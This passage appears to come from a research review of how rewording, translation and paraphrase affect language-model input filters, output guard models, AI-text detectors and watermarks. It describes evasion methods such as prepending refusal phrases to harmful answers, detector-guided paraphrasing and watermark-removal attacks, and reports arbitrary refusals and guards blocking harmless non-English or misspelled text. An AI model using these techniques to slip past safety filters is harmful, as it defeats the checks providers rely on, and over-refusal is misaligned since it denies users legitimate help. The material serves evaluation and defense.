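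The study also tested whether a model's refusals were consistent with its other decisions. It matched each refused prompt with the five most similar prompts that the model had answered, then calculated a "confusion" score from differences in how the model processed the refused prompt and the answered ones. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B both refused just under 5% of prompts, but 41% of Mistral's refusals had a high confusion score, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's. A model that rarely refuses can therefore still refuse in ways that look arbitrary to users.

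The score is an indirect measure because it depends heavily on how predictable each text was to the model. Some of the prompts may not have been entirely harmless, since automated classifiers selected them for a moderate level of apparent risk. The direct count by Zhou and colleagues is easier to interpret but covers fewer prompts.

Contradictory refusals also make honest users behave more like attackers. Someone who gets an unreasonable refusal will often rephrase the question and try again, so repeated rewording is weak evidence of bad intent.

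### Other languages

Translation changes every word of a request but keeps most of its meaning. Earlier research found that translation weakened safeguards most in *low-resource* languages, which have relatively little training text. Recent results are more mixed. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected 1.9 million answers to harmful prompts in ten languages from 61 model configurations, each a model paired with a randomness setting.

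In 22 configurations, the models were less safe in English than in low-resource languages. xAI's Grok models gave unsafe answers to 22% of the English prompts and 12% of the Bengali ones. OpenAI's models more often followed the expected pattern, failing most often in Swahili or Javanese. A model might seem safer in Bengali because it misunderstood the question, but the researchers estimated that Grok did so in only about 2% of its answers. Like Zhou and colleagues, they measured whole models.

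Separate filters seem to depend more on English. In *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, every family of guard models scored highest on the English version, so English tests overstate how well these models protect speakers of other languages.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger isolated the effect of language by translating the user's request into German, French, Turkish, Swahili or Amharic and leaving the agent's action unchanged. They compared the changes in verdict with those caused by a trivial change in spacing. For the nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, translation into French changed an extra 1.5% of verdicts, and translation into Amharic changed an extra 4.4%. English rewording had less effect than translation on every guard.

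The errors depended on the size of the guard. Some of the smallest guards missed up to 7.4 percentage points more attacks, and several medium-sized ones blocked up to 5 points more harmless actions. Frontier models shifted by about one point at most. These are averages, and some individual failures were much larger. One Turkish request raised the share of associated actions that one guard blocked from 12% to 92%.

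The most stable guard in the study, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave exactly the same verdicts when it wasn't shown the user's request. It could ignore the translation because the action was enough to judge by. An input classifier usually has only the request to judge, so this result gives little reason to expect input classifiers to be as stable.

Training can also make a filter treat unfamiliar languages as suspicious. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on an open-weight input classifier, warns that this can happen when developers translate harmful training examples to disguise them. If most of the Swahili examples are harmful, the filter can learn that Swahili itself is a sign of harm. It would then score well on translated attacks but block ordinary Swahili speakers, much as Granite Guardian blocked people who made typing errors. HaloGuard's developers tried to prevent this by including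 46 languages in both the harmful and the harmless examples.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies tested a deployed frontier model's input classifier against a model dedicated to rewording. The closest evidence is that open-weight guard models missed between 3% and 51% of hand-written veiled requests. Deployed classifiers could do better because some companies train them on many rewordings of the same content. They could also do worse, because they usually need much lower false positive rates and a rewriting model can produce far more variations than a researcher writing by hand.

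A provider could run the experiment on its own system, where it can see the input classifier's scores separately from the main model's refusals. It would need to keep the classifier's threshold at its production setting and check that each rewording preserved the original intent. It would also need to reword harmless requests with the same model, because otherwise the classifier could appear to detect harmful meaning when it had only learned to recognise the rewriting model's style.

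## How far rewording weakens output filters

An output filter checks the answer, which the safeguarded model writes. A rewriting model controls only the wording of the prompt, so rewording a request weakens an output filter mainly to the extent that this wording carries over into the answer.

Suppose a reader asks the mystery publisher's chatbot, "Was the man with the roses behind the unpleasantness in the greenhouse?" A natural reply is "Yes, the man with the roses was behind it." This reply gives away the ending without the words "gardener" or "murder", just by reusing the question's terms, as people do in conversation.

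### How the question's words reach the answer

Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, measured this habit in real ChatGPT conversations. For each of 100 common nouns, Blevins calculated how much likelier a speaker was to use the noun when the other side had just used it:

P(noun in reply | noun in previous message) − P(noun in reply)

In English, ChatGPT averaged 0.442 and its users 0.141. Two collections of conversations between people scored between 0.10 and 0.13. ChatGPT also scored higher than its users in the other seven languages. Part of the effect comes from the topic, since a question about gardens usually gets an answer about gardens, but that is also true when people talk to each other.

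The conversations involved only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and newer models may echo their users less. In *Do language models accommodate their users?* (Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth, 2025), 16 open-weight models took over one side of existing human conversations. The models often matched the other speaker's style more closely than the original person had. Models trained to follow instructions generally did so less, although they repeated more names than people did. Neither study covered harmful requests, where a model might add warnings or more explicit terms of its own.

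The prompt can also affect the filter directly. Many open-weight guard models are exchange classifiers, meaning they read the prompt along with the answer, even when instructed to judge only the answer. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested three versions of Llama Guard on a blank answer. On average, the guards gave it a 62% to 63% probability of being safe after a harmless prompt and 16% to 29% after a harmful one. A blank answer is harmless after either prompt, so their scores depended partly on the prompt. A disguised prompt might therefore make the same answer look safer to the filter.

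### Paraphrasing the answer itself

Pinneri and Louizos paraphrased the answers directly, which gives the person doing the rewording more control than a real user has. They started with prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset for detecting implicit hate speech. Qwen 1.5 4B, a small open-weight model, answered the prompts, paraphrased its answers and then checked which paraphrases kept the meaning.

Six guard models scored the results: a smaller version (1 or 2 billion parameters) and a larger one (8 or 9 billion) of Llama Guard 3, Granite Guardian 3.1 and ShieldGemma. Here a score of 0 means unsafe, 1 means safe, and the verdict changes at 0.5. The *label flip rate* is the share of answers for which at least one paraphrase changed the verdict. Pinneri and Louizos calculated it separately for three bands, according to the score of the original answer:

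| Score of the original answer | Label flip rate, range across the six guards |
|---|---|
| Confidently unsafe (up to 0.25) | 36–75% |
| Ambiguous (between 0.25 and 0.75) | 24–83% |
| Confidently safe (0.75 or more) | 0.06–0.8% |

Flips in the ambiguous band are unsurprising because a small change can move the score across the threshold. Those in the confidently unsafe band are more worrying, because a paraphrase had to raise the score by at least 0.25 to change the verdict.

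That band probably contained very few answers. Pinneri and Louizos don't give the numbers, but one guard's flip rate was 35.71%, which matches 5 flips in 14 answers, and another's was 53.12%, which matches 17 in 32. The other rates include 50%, 60% and 75%, which could come from even fewer answers. Larger samples could produce the same percentages, but so many simple fractions would then be quite a coincidence. If the 35.71% did come from 14 answers, its 95% confidence interval would be about 16% to 61%. Flips were common for every guard, but the differences between guards mean little.

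A flip isn't necessarily a missed harmful answer either. The bands depend on the guard's own score, not a human label, so some of the "confidently unsafe" answers may have been harmless. Other paraphrases may have changed the meaning. In one example from a later test in the paper, "Don't let anyone in" becomes "Prevent any unauthorized access", and Llama Guard 3 8B's score rises from 0.21 to 0.90. The second sentence excludes fewer people, so a different verdict might be reasonable.

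Pinneri and Louizos used 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity to test the model that checked the paraphrases. Of the pairs the model accepted as equivalent, only 64% had a rating of at least 4 out of 5, the researchers' standard for equivalence. A much stricter cut-off raised this to 92% but rejected more than 90% of the pairs that were equivalent. The share of faulty paraphrases in the main experiment was probably lower than 36%, because only a quarter of the test pairs were equivalent, and a model asked to paraphrase should produce equivalent sentences more often than that.

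Some of the inconsistency clearly came from errors in the guard models. The researchers also wrote sets of refusals and agreements by hand. For at least one prompt, Llama Guard 3 8B scored "Let's move on to another topic, shall we?" 0.98 lower than a standard refusal, even though changing the subject is harmless whatever the prompt.

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, provide a useful check because people labelled the reworded answers again. The researchers took 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers and had a model rewrite each as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. The new human labels agreed with the old ones at least 99% of the time. Lists made little difference, but stories raised the miss rate of three of the four classifiers:

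| Classifier | Miss rate, original answers | Miss rate, as stories |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 70% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% | 2% |

Llama Guard 3 8B instead blocked more harmless answers when they were written as stories, 18% compared with 12%. This is consistent with its high flip rate in the other study, which counted a text as flipped if even one of several paraphrases changed the verdict. A guard can be unstable on individual texts without missing more harmful ones on average, as with whole models' refusals in the previous section.

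### Training a guard to be consistent

The remedy that Pinneri and Louizos propose needs no human labels. The guard first scores all the paraphrases of an answer. The researchers calculate a shared target score for the set, then fine-tune the guard to bring each score closer to it. For n paraphrases with scores pᵢ and a target p̂, training minimises the average distance:

L = (1/n) Σ |pᵢ − p̂|

This is called an L1 loss. It uses absolute distances, so a score twice as far from the target counts twice as much.

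The mean safety score across paraphrases can be a bad target for training a guard. Suppose five paraphrases of an answer that reveals the murderer get safety scores of 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.95 and 0.98. The guard correctly gives low scores to three of them, but the two high scores pull the mean up to 0.52. Training towards that mean would teach the guard to let all five through.

Pinneri and Louizos therefore designed a *skew-aware* target. They convert the scores to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which spreads out scores near 0 and 1, and use the quartiles to check for a long tail on either side. If a few paraphrases score much higher than the rest, the target is a low score from the main group, such as the 25th percentile. In the example this is 0.20, so training pulls the two high scores down. If the tail is on the low side, the target is around the 75th percentile, and if the scores are roughly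 symmetrical, it is slightly below the middle.

In the experiments, training towards the mean generally produced the fewest flips, but it did this by raising all scores, and some guards no longer rated any answer as confidently unsafe. Accuracy on BeaverTails, a benchmark of human-labelled answers, fell slightly with the mean as the target and also fell with the median. Average accuracy rose with the skew-aware target, and for Llama Guard 3 8B it went from 72.5% to 74.5%.

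The skew-aware target still depends on the guard scoring most paraphrases correctly. If a disguise fools the guard most of the time, the few correct scores become the low tail, and training raises them.

Pinneri and Louizos report that training cut Llama Guard 3 8B's average flip rate from 44.5% to 24.7%, although the rates they list for the three bands after training average 27.8%. This average is a poor measure of the gain because it weights the three bands equally, regardless of how many answers they contain, and can improve even if no verdict changes. The researchers also tried temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of every score by the same constant. A constant above 1 moves scores towards 0.5 but never across it. This reduced the average flip rate to 20.3%, further than training did, just by moving answers from one band to another.

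Dividing the answers at 0.5 instead of into bands avoids the problem:

| Guard model | Flips among answers rated unsafe, before → after | Flips among answers rated safe, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 79% → 37% | 1.3% → 2.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 59% → 50% | 0.5% → 1.6% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 67% → 47% | 4.3% → 3.6% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 80% → 65% | 1.5% → 2.3% |
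| ShieldGemma 2B | 64% → 34% | 0.8% → 3.6% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 59% → 36% | 1.1% → 1.8% |

By this measure, the training helped every guard with answers it rated unsafe, but Llama Guard 3 8B improved only a little. Flips among answers rated safe became more common for five of the six guards. These percentages are small, but they could mean many more false alarms when most traffic is harmless. ShieldGemma 9B also remained inaccurate, scoring 48% on BeaverTails before training and 49% after.

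The gains from training carried over only partly to pirate talk, legalese and the other unfamiliar styles. Before training, these styles flipped between 6% and 49% of the confidently safe answers, compared with less than 1% for ordinary paraphrases. The guards seem to have treated odd language as a sign of harm, much as Granite Guardian did with misspelled prompts. Training reduced flips among confidently unsafe answers for all six guards. Among confidently safe answers, it reduced flips for three guards and increased them for the other three, including Llama Guard 3 8B (6.5% to 10.0%) and Granite Guardian 3.1 8B (18.9% to 26.9%).

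### Refusals as a sign of safety

Some guards have learned a more specific shortcut, which is to treat an answer as safe if it contains a refusal. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the training data. Developers often get their examples of safe answers from aligned models, which tend to refuse harmful requests, and their examples of harmful answers from unaligned models, which don't. In WildGuardMix, a widely used training set, all 10,651 refusals to harmful prompts were labelled harmless. In another set, only 114 of 19,750 refusals were labelled harmful.

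The mystery chatbot might reply, "I can't reveal the ending, but don't expect the man with the roses at the reunion." A filter that had learned the shortcut would give too much weight to the first half of the sentence. This can happen without the user planning it, because models often hedge when answering questions that seem sensitive.

Feng and colleagues added refusal phrases to harmful answers and left the rest of each answer unchanged. They tried three phrases and counted how often at least one of them changed a guard's verdict from harmful to harmless. As a control, they did the same with three sentences that weren't refusals. These are the results with the phrase at the start of the answer:

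| Guard model | Flipped by a refusal phrase | Flipped by a control sentence |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 4.9% | 3.6% |

The first three guards were trained on the two unbalanced datasets. The two Nemotron guards were trained on data based on Aegis2, whose developers added 5,200 safe answers that explained the harm, offered other help or changed the subject as well as refusing. These more varied examples probably explain much of the difference, although the guards also differ in other ways. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, whose training data isn't public, had the same weakness, with rates of 6% to 18%. The weakness was generally worse in the smaller version of a guard and also appeared when the phrase came in the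 middle or at the end of an answer.

The researchers removed most of the effect without retraining the guards' existing parameters, by switching off the internal components most involved in the shortcut (between 0.7% and 8.6% of those they examined). Across seven guards, the average flip rate fell from 16.39% to 3.44%. The guards remained about as good at recognising real refusals and harmful answers, so they apparently don't need the shortcut to recognise refusals.

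Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, ran a similar test on newer guards, adding fixed sentences to 300 harmful answers. Llama Guard 4 reversed 1.7% of its correct verdicts when the sentences changed only the tone, and up to 12.3% when they made a new claim, such as that the material had a legitimate purpose. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-safeguard-20b never reversed more than 0.3%, which is less than its verdicts varied when it judged the same text repeatedly.

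The judge's instructions also affected its error rate. GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose model acting as a judge, reversed 19.9% of its correct verdicts when a refusal came before the harmful text. It reversed only 1.7% when given shorter instructions to ignore tone and framing and look only for usable harmful content. Both this study and the one by Feng and colleagues left the harmful text unchanged, which makes errors easier to identify than in tests that paraphrase it. But the results don't show how a guard would handle an answer whose own wording had changed.

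### When a different model writes the answer

A guard's reliability also depends on which model wrote the answer. Liu and colleagues studied this by measuring *calibration*, or how well a guard's confidence matches its accuracy. If a well-calibrated guard is 90% confident in each of 100 verdicts, about 90 are correct. On four collections of answers, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 11 to 28 percentage points for the nine guards tested. Several guards were more than 90% confident in most of their verdicts, including many wrong ones. Moving the threshold slightly won't catch a harmful answer that a guard confidently rates as safe.

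The researchers then compared the guards on answers to jailbreak prompts from ten different models. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful answers a guard catches with the share of its flagged answers that are harmful. Llama Guard 3 scored 60% on answers from Llama 2 and 91% on those from Starling, another open-weight model. WildGuard's scores had a narrower range, from 80% to 95%, perhaps because its training data included answers from a more diverse set of models. Some models refuse more often than others, and F1 tends to fall when few of the answers are harmful, so some of this variation may be unrelated to style.

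These guards date from 2024 or earlier, but the problem is relevant to rewording because a prompt can make one model write in many styles. A company that filters its own model's answers has an advantage because it can train the filter on that model's answers to many kinds of reworded prompts.

### Small open guards and frontier filters

Most of these results come from open-weight guards with 13 billion parameters or fewer, and none come from the filters that frontier providers run. Larger versions were usually less vulnerable to refusal phrases, and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b resisted every added sentence. In the easier test by Demirkiran and Ernstberger, rewording in English changed at most 1.4% more of the general-purpose guards' verdicts than a trivial edit did. Frontier filters may therefore be considerably more stable than the guards that Pinneri and Louizos tested, especially where companies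 train them on varied wordings.

Their stricter thresholds could instead mean that the flip rates above, which mostly use a threshold of 0.5, understate how often rewording gets harmful answers through. For example, if a provider blocked only answers with a safety score below 0.1, rewording that raised a harmful answer's score from 0.05 to 0.15 would get it through, but a test at 0.5 would record no flip.

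## Paraphrase against AI-text detectors and watermarks, and what carries over

Much of the research on paraphrase concerns a different kind of filter, which estimates whether a person or a model wrote a text. Suppose the mystery publisher holds an essay contest for readers and wants to reject essays written by chatbots. An entrant can launder an essay by having a strong model write it and then a weaker one reword it. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) point out in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* that this makes sense for someone who wants the strong model's quality without its traces.

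Researchers have tested these detectors against paraphrase since 2023, often at a fixed false positive rate. The results apply to harm filters only where the detectors and the filters fail for the same reasons.

### How the detectors work

A *trained detector* is a classifier that learns from texts labelled as human or machine. It can use any pattern that separates the two groups in its training data, even one that has nothing to do with authorship. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) cites an analysis by Voznyuk and Grabovoy of datasets for testing detectors, which found that line breaks alone were enough to separate human from machine writing in several collections of scientific text.

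A *statistical detector* needs no labelled examples. It uses a language model to calculate how probable each word in a text is, given the words before it. Models tend to produce probable words, so machine text usually scores higher than human text. DetectGPT, one such detector, also makes small changes to the text and recalculates its probability. These changes tend to make machine text less probable, because its original wording was already probable, but they affect human text less consistently.

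A *watermark* needs the cooperation of the company that runs the model, because software adds the signal while the model writes. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, studied a common design. Before each new token, the software uses a secret rule and the preceding token to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, then makes the green tokens somewhat more likely. The lists change at every position, so readers are unlikely to notice. Anyone who knows the rule can recreate the lists and count the green tokens. If a fraction γ of the vocabulary is green, and s of the T tokens in a text are green, the strength of the evidence is

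z = (s − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would produce, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the green-token count in text without a watermark. With γ = 0.25, a 200-token passage by a person should contain about 50 green tokens. A passage with 100 has a z of about 8, which would practically never happen by chance. If a paraphrase reduces the 100 to 60, z falls to 1.6, which about one human passage in 20 would reach.

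Paraphrase damages this kind of watermark by replacing green tokens with others. Because each list depends on the preceding token, replacing a token also changes the list for the next one, even if that one stays the same.

A watermark works best when the model has many acceptable ways to continue. In *Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models*, Bahri and Wieting (2025) contrast the question "Where is Mount Whitney?" with a request for a dreamy haiku about a trail in California. The factual question has few sensible answers, so the software has little opportunity to favour green tokens.

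### The 2023 experiments

In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) trained a model with 11 billion parameters to paraphrase whole paragraphs. They applied it once to each 300-token text and set every detector to flag 1% of human texts. With the heaviest rewording, DetectGPT's detection rate on texts from GPT-2 fell from 70.3% to 4.6%. On an automatic measure of similarity, about 94% of those paraphrases were closer to the original than human paraphrases are to each other on average.

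This is the most dramatic result in the study, and it comes from an old, small model whose text DetectGPT could recognise fairly well. DetectGPT caught only 14% of texts from a larger model, OPT-13B, before paraphrasing. OpenAI's trained detector, which the company later withdrew for low accuracy, caught 22% of the GPT-2 texts before paraphrasing and 15% after. The watermark held up best of the existing methods, but its detection rate still fell from 100% to 57%.

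Krishna and colleagues proposed *retrieval* as a defence. The provider stores everything its model writes and searches the store for the output most similar to a suspect text. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the provider concludes that its model wrote the original. With 15 million stored outputs, this method detected 97% of paraphrases of book-like passages and 80% of paraphrases of Wikipedia-like ones, at a 1% false positive rate.

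The most successful version of this search used BM25, a standard algorithm that ranks documents by the words they share with a query, although people often describe the method as a search by meaning. In one comparison, BM25 caught 95% of the heaviest paraphrases, while a search using numerical representations of meaning caught 75%. An essay about the gardener's alibi will probably still contain "gardener", "alibi" and the characters' names after a paraphrase. The experiment therefore shows that enough content survives for a search to find it, but not that the search has to be based on meaning.

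Retrieval covers only the provider's own outputs, requires storing users' conversations and works poorly on very short texts. With 20-word extracts, it caught fewer than 25% of paraphrases. Sadasivan and colleagues also found that five rounds of paraphrasing reduced the detection rate from nearly 100% to below 60%.

*Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) points out that a failed match can mean either that the paraphrase lost the original meaning or that the search missed an equivalent text. Both probably happened. In a separate check of the same paraphraser, people rated how well the paraphrases preserved content on a five-point scale, and 70% of first-round paraphrases received one of the top two grades, compared with 61% of fifth-round ones.

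### Detectors in 2025 and 2026

Ordinary paraphrasing is less effective against newer detectors. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026) tested nine detectors with Krishna and colleagues' paraphraser. The AUC rose for five of them, but at a 1% false positive rate, the share of machine texts detected fell for all nine, by 3 to 23 percentage points. For Binoculars, one of the best detectors in the study, the AUC rose from 0.85 to 0.94 after paraphrasing, while the detection rate fell from 74% to 68%.

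Shill and Nandi explain that the paraphraser left its own signature on the texts and made their detector scores more uniform. Low-scoring machine texts rose above many human texts, which raised the AUC. Some very high-scoring ones fell below the strict threshold.

Paraphrasing designed for evasion still does much more damage. Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Paraphrasing*, compared ordinary paraphrasing with a version in which a detector's scores guided the rewording. These are some of the detection rates at a 1% false positive rate:

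| Detector | Original | Ordinary paraphrase | Guided paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE (trained) | 77% | 62% | 14% |
| RADAR (trained to resist paraphrase) | 12% | 14% | 4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (statistical) | 32% | 33% | 0.3% |
| Green-list watermark | 100% | 30% | 13% |
| Average of all eight detectors | 47% | 28% | 8% |

Cheng and colleagues report that guided paraphrasing reduced detection by an average of 88% in relative terms, and ordinary paraphrasing by 30%. These figures give equal weight to detectors that caught fewer than one text in five to begin with, so the averages in the bottom row better show how much detection remained.

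Guidance from one detector also helped paraphrases evade the others. Cheng and colleagues suggest that good detectors learn similar patterns of human writing, so a text that passes one tends to pass the rest. Quality seemed to drop only slightly, as 87% of the guided paraphrases scored 4 or 5 out of 5, but a language model gave those ratings.

### Watermarks under paraphrase

Schäfer, Pilaszewicz and Wunder (2026), in *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings*, tested token-level watermarks alongside *semantic* ones, which use meaning to decide which words or sentences to favour. Each text was about 200 tokens long, and the researchers set the thresholds to flag 1% of unwatermarked English text:

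| Watermark | What determines the signal | Original | Paraphrased | In German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | Preceding tokens | 99.9% | 19.9% | 2.7% |
| SynthID (Google) | Preceding tokens | 99.9% | 42.3% | 2.3% |
| k-SemStamp | Meaning of each sentence | 81.9% | 24.1% | 0.1% |
| ATW | Meaning of the preceding text | 100% | 64.6% | 1.3% |
| DEW | Meaning of the preceding text and of each candidate token | 99.9% | 54.3% | 52.1% |

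The researchers designed DEW themselves. It gives tokens with similar meanings similar scores, which probably explains why it survived translation much better than the rest.

k-SemStamp places the watermark in sentence meaning most directly. Software represents the meaning of a sentence as a point in a space and divides the space into regions, some of which a secret key marks as allowed. The model keeps rewriting a sentence until its point lands in an allowed region. A paraphrase should land nearby, usually in the same region. In the test, though, the method caught fewer paraphrases than SynthID did, and generating text took about twelve times as long as with DEW. The points only approximate meaning, so a paraphrase can cross a boundary without changing what the sentence means. A paraphrase that splits or merges sentences would cause further errors.

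At their best settings, five of the six semantic watermarks in the study by Schäfer and colleagues caught more paraphrases than any token-level watermark, but even the best of them missed more than a third. *PASA* (2026), which proposes another semantic watermark, also reports that it survived paraphrasing better than token-level ones.

In that test, the paraphrasing model was much more capable than the model that wrote the texts, and the researchers didn't measure how often paraphrased text without a watermark would trigger a false alarm, which complicates the results. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) addressed both problems in a test of a different watermark. After a small open-weight model paraphrased the texts, detection fell to 35% on texts from one model and 57% on texts from another, so a weak paraphraser can evidently remove much of a watermark. The detector flagged at most 1.1% of paraphrased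 texts without a watermark.

Bahri and Wieting found that after paraphrasing, watermark detection on 100-token texts was close to guessing (50%, since half of the texts were model-written), while other detectors still classified about 70% to 80% of texts correctly. In *VOW*, Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also found that paraphrasing greatly weakened every watermark they tested, and they recommend watermark audits only for text that is still relatively intact.

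### Longer texts

Kirchenbauer and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in 2023 because they looked at how watermark evidence accumulates. A paraphrase usually keeps some phrases from the original, so slightly too many tokens remain green. Suppose the share of green tokens is γ(1 + ε), so ε is the relative excess over chance. The number of tokens needed to reach a given z is then

T = z²(1 − γ) / (γε²)

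With γ = 0.25 and a required z of 4, detecting the watermark takes 48 tokens if half of them are green. If a paraphrase reduces the green share to 30%, ε is 0.2 and detection takes 1,200 tokens. Halving the green share's excess over γ quadruples the required length.

After machine paraphrasing, the watermark's AUC was above 0.85 for 200-token texts and above 0.9 for 600-token texts. Fourteen experienced writers also tried to remove the watermark by hand, with prizes offered for success. Detecting it in their versions usually took about 800 tokens, at a threshold that would flag one unwatermarked text in 100,000.

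These results are compatible with the low detection rates that Schäfer and colleagues found with a strict threshold and 200-token texts. Length would help the publisher judge a long essay but not a two-sentence comment.

### A ceiling on detection

Sadasivan and colleagues proved a limit that applies to any detector that assigns a score to each text, however well its developers design it. The limit depends on the *total variation distance* (TV) between human and machine writing. To find it, consider every possible set of texts and compare the probability that a machine text falls in the set with the probability that a human text does. TV is the largest difference. It is 0 if the two sources write in exactly the same way and 1 if they never produce the same text. The result is

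AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

The texts that a detector flags at a given threshold form one such set. The detection rate is the probability that a machine text falls in it, and the false positive rate is the probability that a human text does. Their difference can't exceed TV, so the detection rate is at most the false positive rate plus TV, and it can never exceed 1. AUC is the area under a graph of the detection rate against the false positive rate. The best conceivable graph starts at a height of TV, climbs until it reaches 1, and stays there. The area under it is

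(1 − TV)²/2 + TV(1 − TV) + TV = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If TV is 0.2, the ceiling is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. The limit is more severe at a strict threshold, where a detector with a 1% false positive rate can catch at most 21% of machine texts.

Suppose the publisher's chatbot writes "whilst" instead of "while" 60% of the time, and readers do so 40% of the time. With one such choice to examine, a detector has a TV of 0.2. With 100 independent choices in an essay, TV rises to about 0.96 and the ceiling to more than 0.99. Kirchenbauer and colleagues cite a similar theoretical result by Chakraborty and colleagues, that an ideal detector can always succeed with enough text if some difference remains between human and AI writing.

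Sadasivan and colleagues argue that detection will get harder as models become better at imitating people, because the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text will fall. In their estimates, TV fell as model size increased, but they used small models and acknowledge that measuring TV exactly on real text is extremely difficult. Companies also train chatbots to be helpful rather than to write like a typical person, so TV may not fall with every improvement.

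The ceiling leaves two ways to improve detection. A watermark deliberately increases the total variation distance between human and machine text, and Sadasivan and colleagues accept that this can bring the ceiling close to 1 until someone paraphrases the text. Krishna and colleagues argue that retrieval avoids this limit because it uses a record of what the model wrote and doesn't need human and machine writing to differ in general.

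### Whether every watermark is removable

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that *strong* watermarks are impossible under certain assumptions. A watermark is strong if an attacker with limited computing power can't remove it without significantly reducing the text's quality. The attacker in the proof makes a small random change to the text, checks whether the text is still as good a response to the prompt, and keeps the change if it is. After enough changes, the text is close to a random choice from all the good responses. A watermark with few false positives can mark only a small share of those responses, so the final text probably doesn't carry it.

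The proof mainly assumes that the attacker can judge quality and that the small changes lead reasonably quickly from any good response to another, fairly random one, a property known as *rapid mixing*. The attacker doesn't have to preserve the meaning. In the essay contest, any other essay that would get the same grade is good enough. Zhang and colleagues used the attack to remove three watermarks with only a small loss of quality, as judged by GPT-4.

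Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested both assumptions in *Sandcastles in the Storm* and found problems with each. Language models could still identify which of two starting texts a reworded text came from in all 4,555 tests, after as many as 1,000 changes. The best automatic judge of quality had an F1 score of only 77% against human verdicts. The attacks removed the watermark 26% of the time on average, and only 10% of the time once people excluded texts that had become worse.

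These results weaken the case that an attacker can remove every watermark in practice, but they don't contradict the proof, which applies only where its assumptions hold. An attack can also succeed without rapid mixing, since a text may lose its watermark and still resemble the original. In the test by Schäfer and colleagues, a single paraphrase hid the KGW watermark about 80% of the time. Harel-Canada and colleagues used longer texts, including 500-word articles, so more of the watermark may have survived.

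### Authorship and harmfulness

A chatbot and a person can write essays that make the same argument, so the evidence of authorship within a text comes mostly from its surface form. A paraphrase can erase that evidence and leave the essay just as good. It can also make it unclear who should count as the author. Bahri and Wieting acknowledge an objection to testing detectors on paraphrases at all, since a thoroughly paraphrased text is arguably no longer the original model's. The same problem arises when a model rewrites human text. *Humanized but Still True?* cites a benchmark on which two detectors flagged 91% to 94% of text that came straight from a model but only 15% to 31% of human text that a model had rewritten. Whether the lower rates are a failure depends on whether the person or the model counts as the author of the rewritten text.

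A text's harmfulness depends mainly on its meaning, which a successful paraphrase has to keep. For example, an answer that reveals the murderer in a mystery can call him "the gardener", "the man who tends the roses" or "the person with the greenhouse key", but it has to identify him somehow.

The ceiling on AUC therefore has different consequences for harm filters. It holds for any two groups of texts, including harmful and harmless ones. If every harmful text differs in meaning from every harmless one, the two groups don't overlap, so TV and the ceiling are both 1, even if a rewriting model gives all the texts the same style. A perfect filter is then possible in principle, although developers may not be able to build it.

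But if people with harmful and harmless purposes send the same requests, TV is low and no filter that judges only the text can separate them. For example, Brown and colleagues describe fraudulent job applicants who asked for ordinary cover letters. The ceiling supports the decomposition view in such cases, because the difficulty comes from what the messages have in common, not from their wording.

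The proof by Zhang and colleagues is also much weaker when applied to harmfulness. Their attack works because there are many good essays without a watermark. But if a reader asks who the murderer is, for example, every good answer reveals it, so an ideal spoiler filter would flag them all, and random changes would never lead to a good answer that passed. A real filter would miss some good answers, and the attack might still find them, but its success would depend on flaws in that filter, such as the reliance on wording that led guard models to change their verdicts after a paraphrase. Better training could reduce those flaws.

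The timing of the rewording also limits the comparison. The contest entrant rewords the essay after the strong model has finished it, and the detector receives only the final version. A provider's output filter checks the answer before a weak model outside the company can reword it. Detector results are thus more relevant to input filters, which do receive reworded text. But the strong model must still understand the reworded request well enough to answer it, so the attacker has less freedom than someone rewording a finished essay.

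### What carries over

**Overfitting to style.** Trained detectors and harm filters can both learn accidental features of their training data. *ARB* (2026) cites a test in which trained detectors with nearly perfect scores lost 12 to 13 percentage points of accuracy when the machine-written answers were translations, summaries or paraphrases of the originals. For eight of Shill and Nandi's nine detectors, which model wrote the text had more effect than any alteration. In the study by Liu and colleagues, guard models' scores also varied considerably with the model that wrote the answers.

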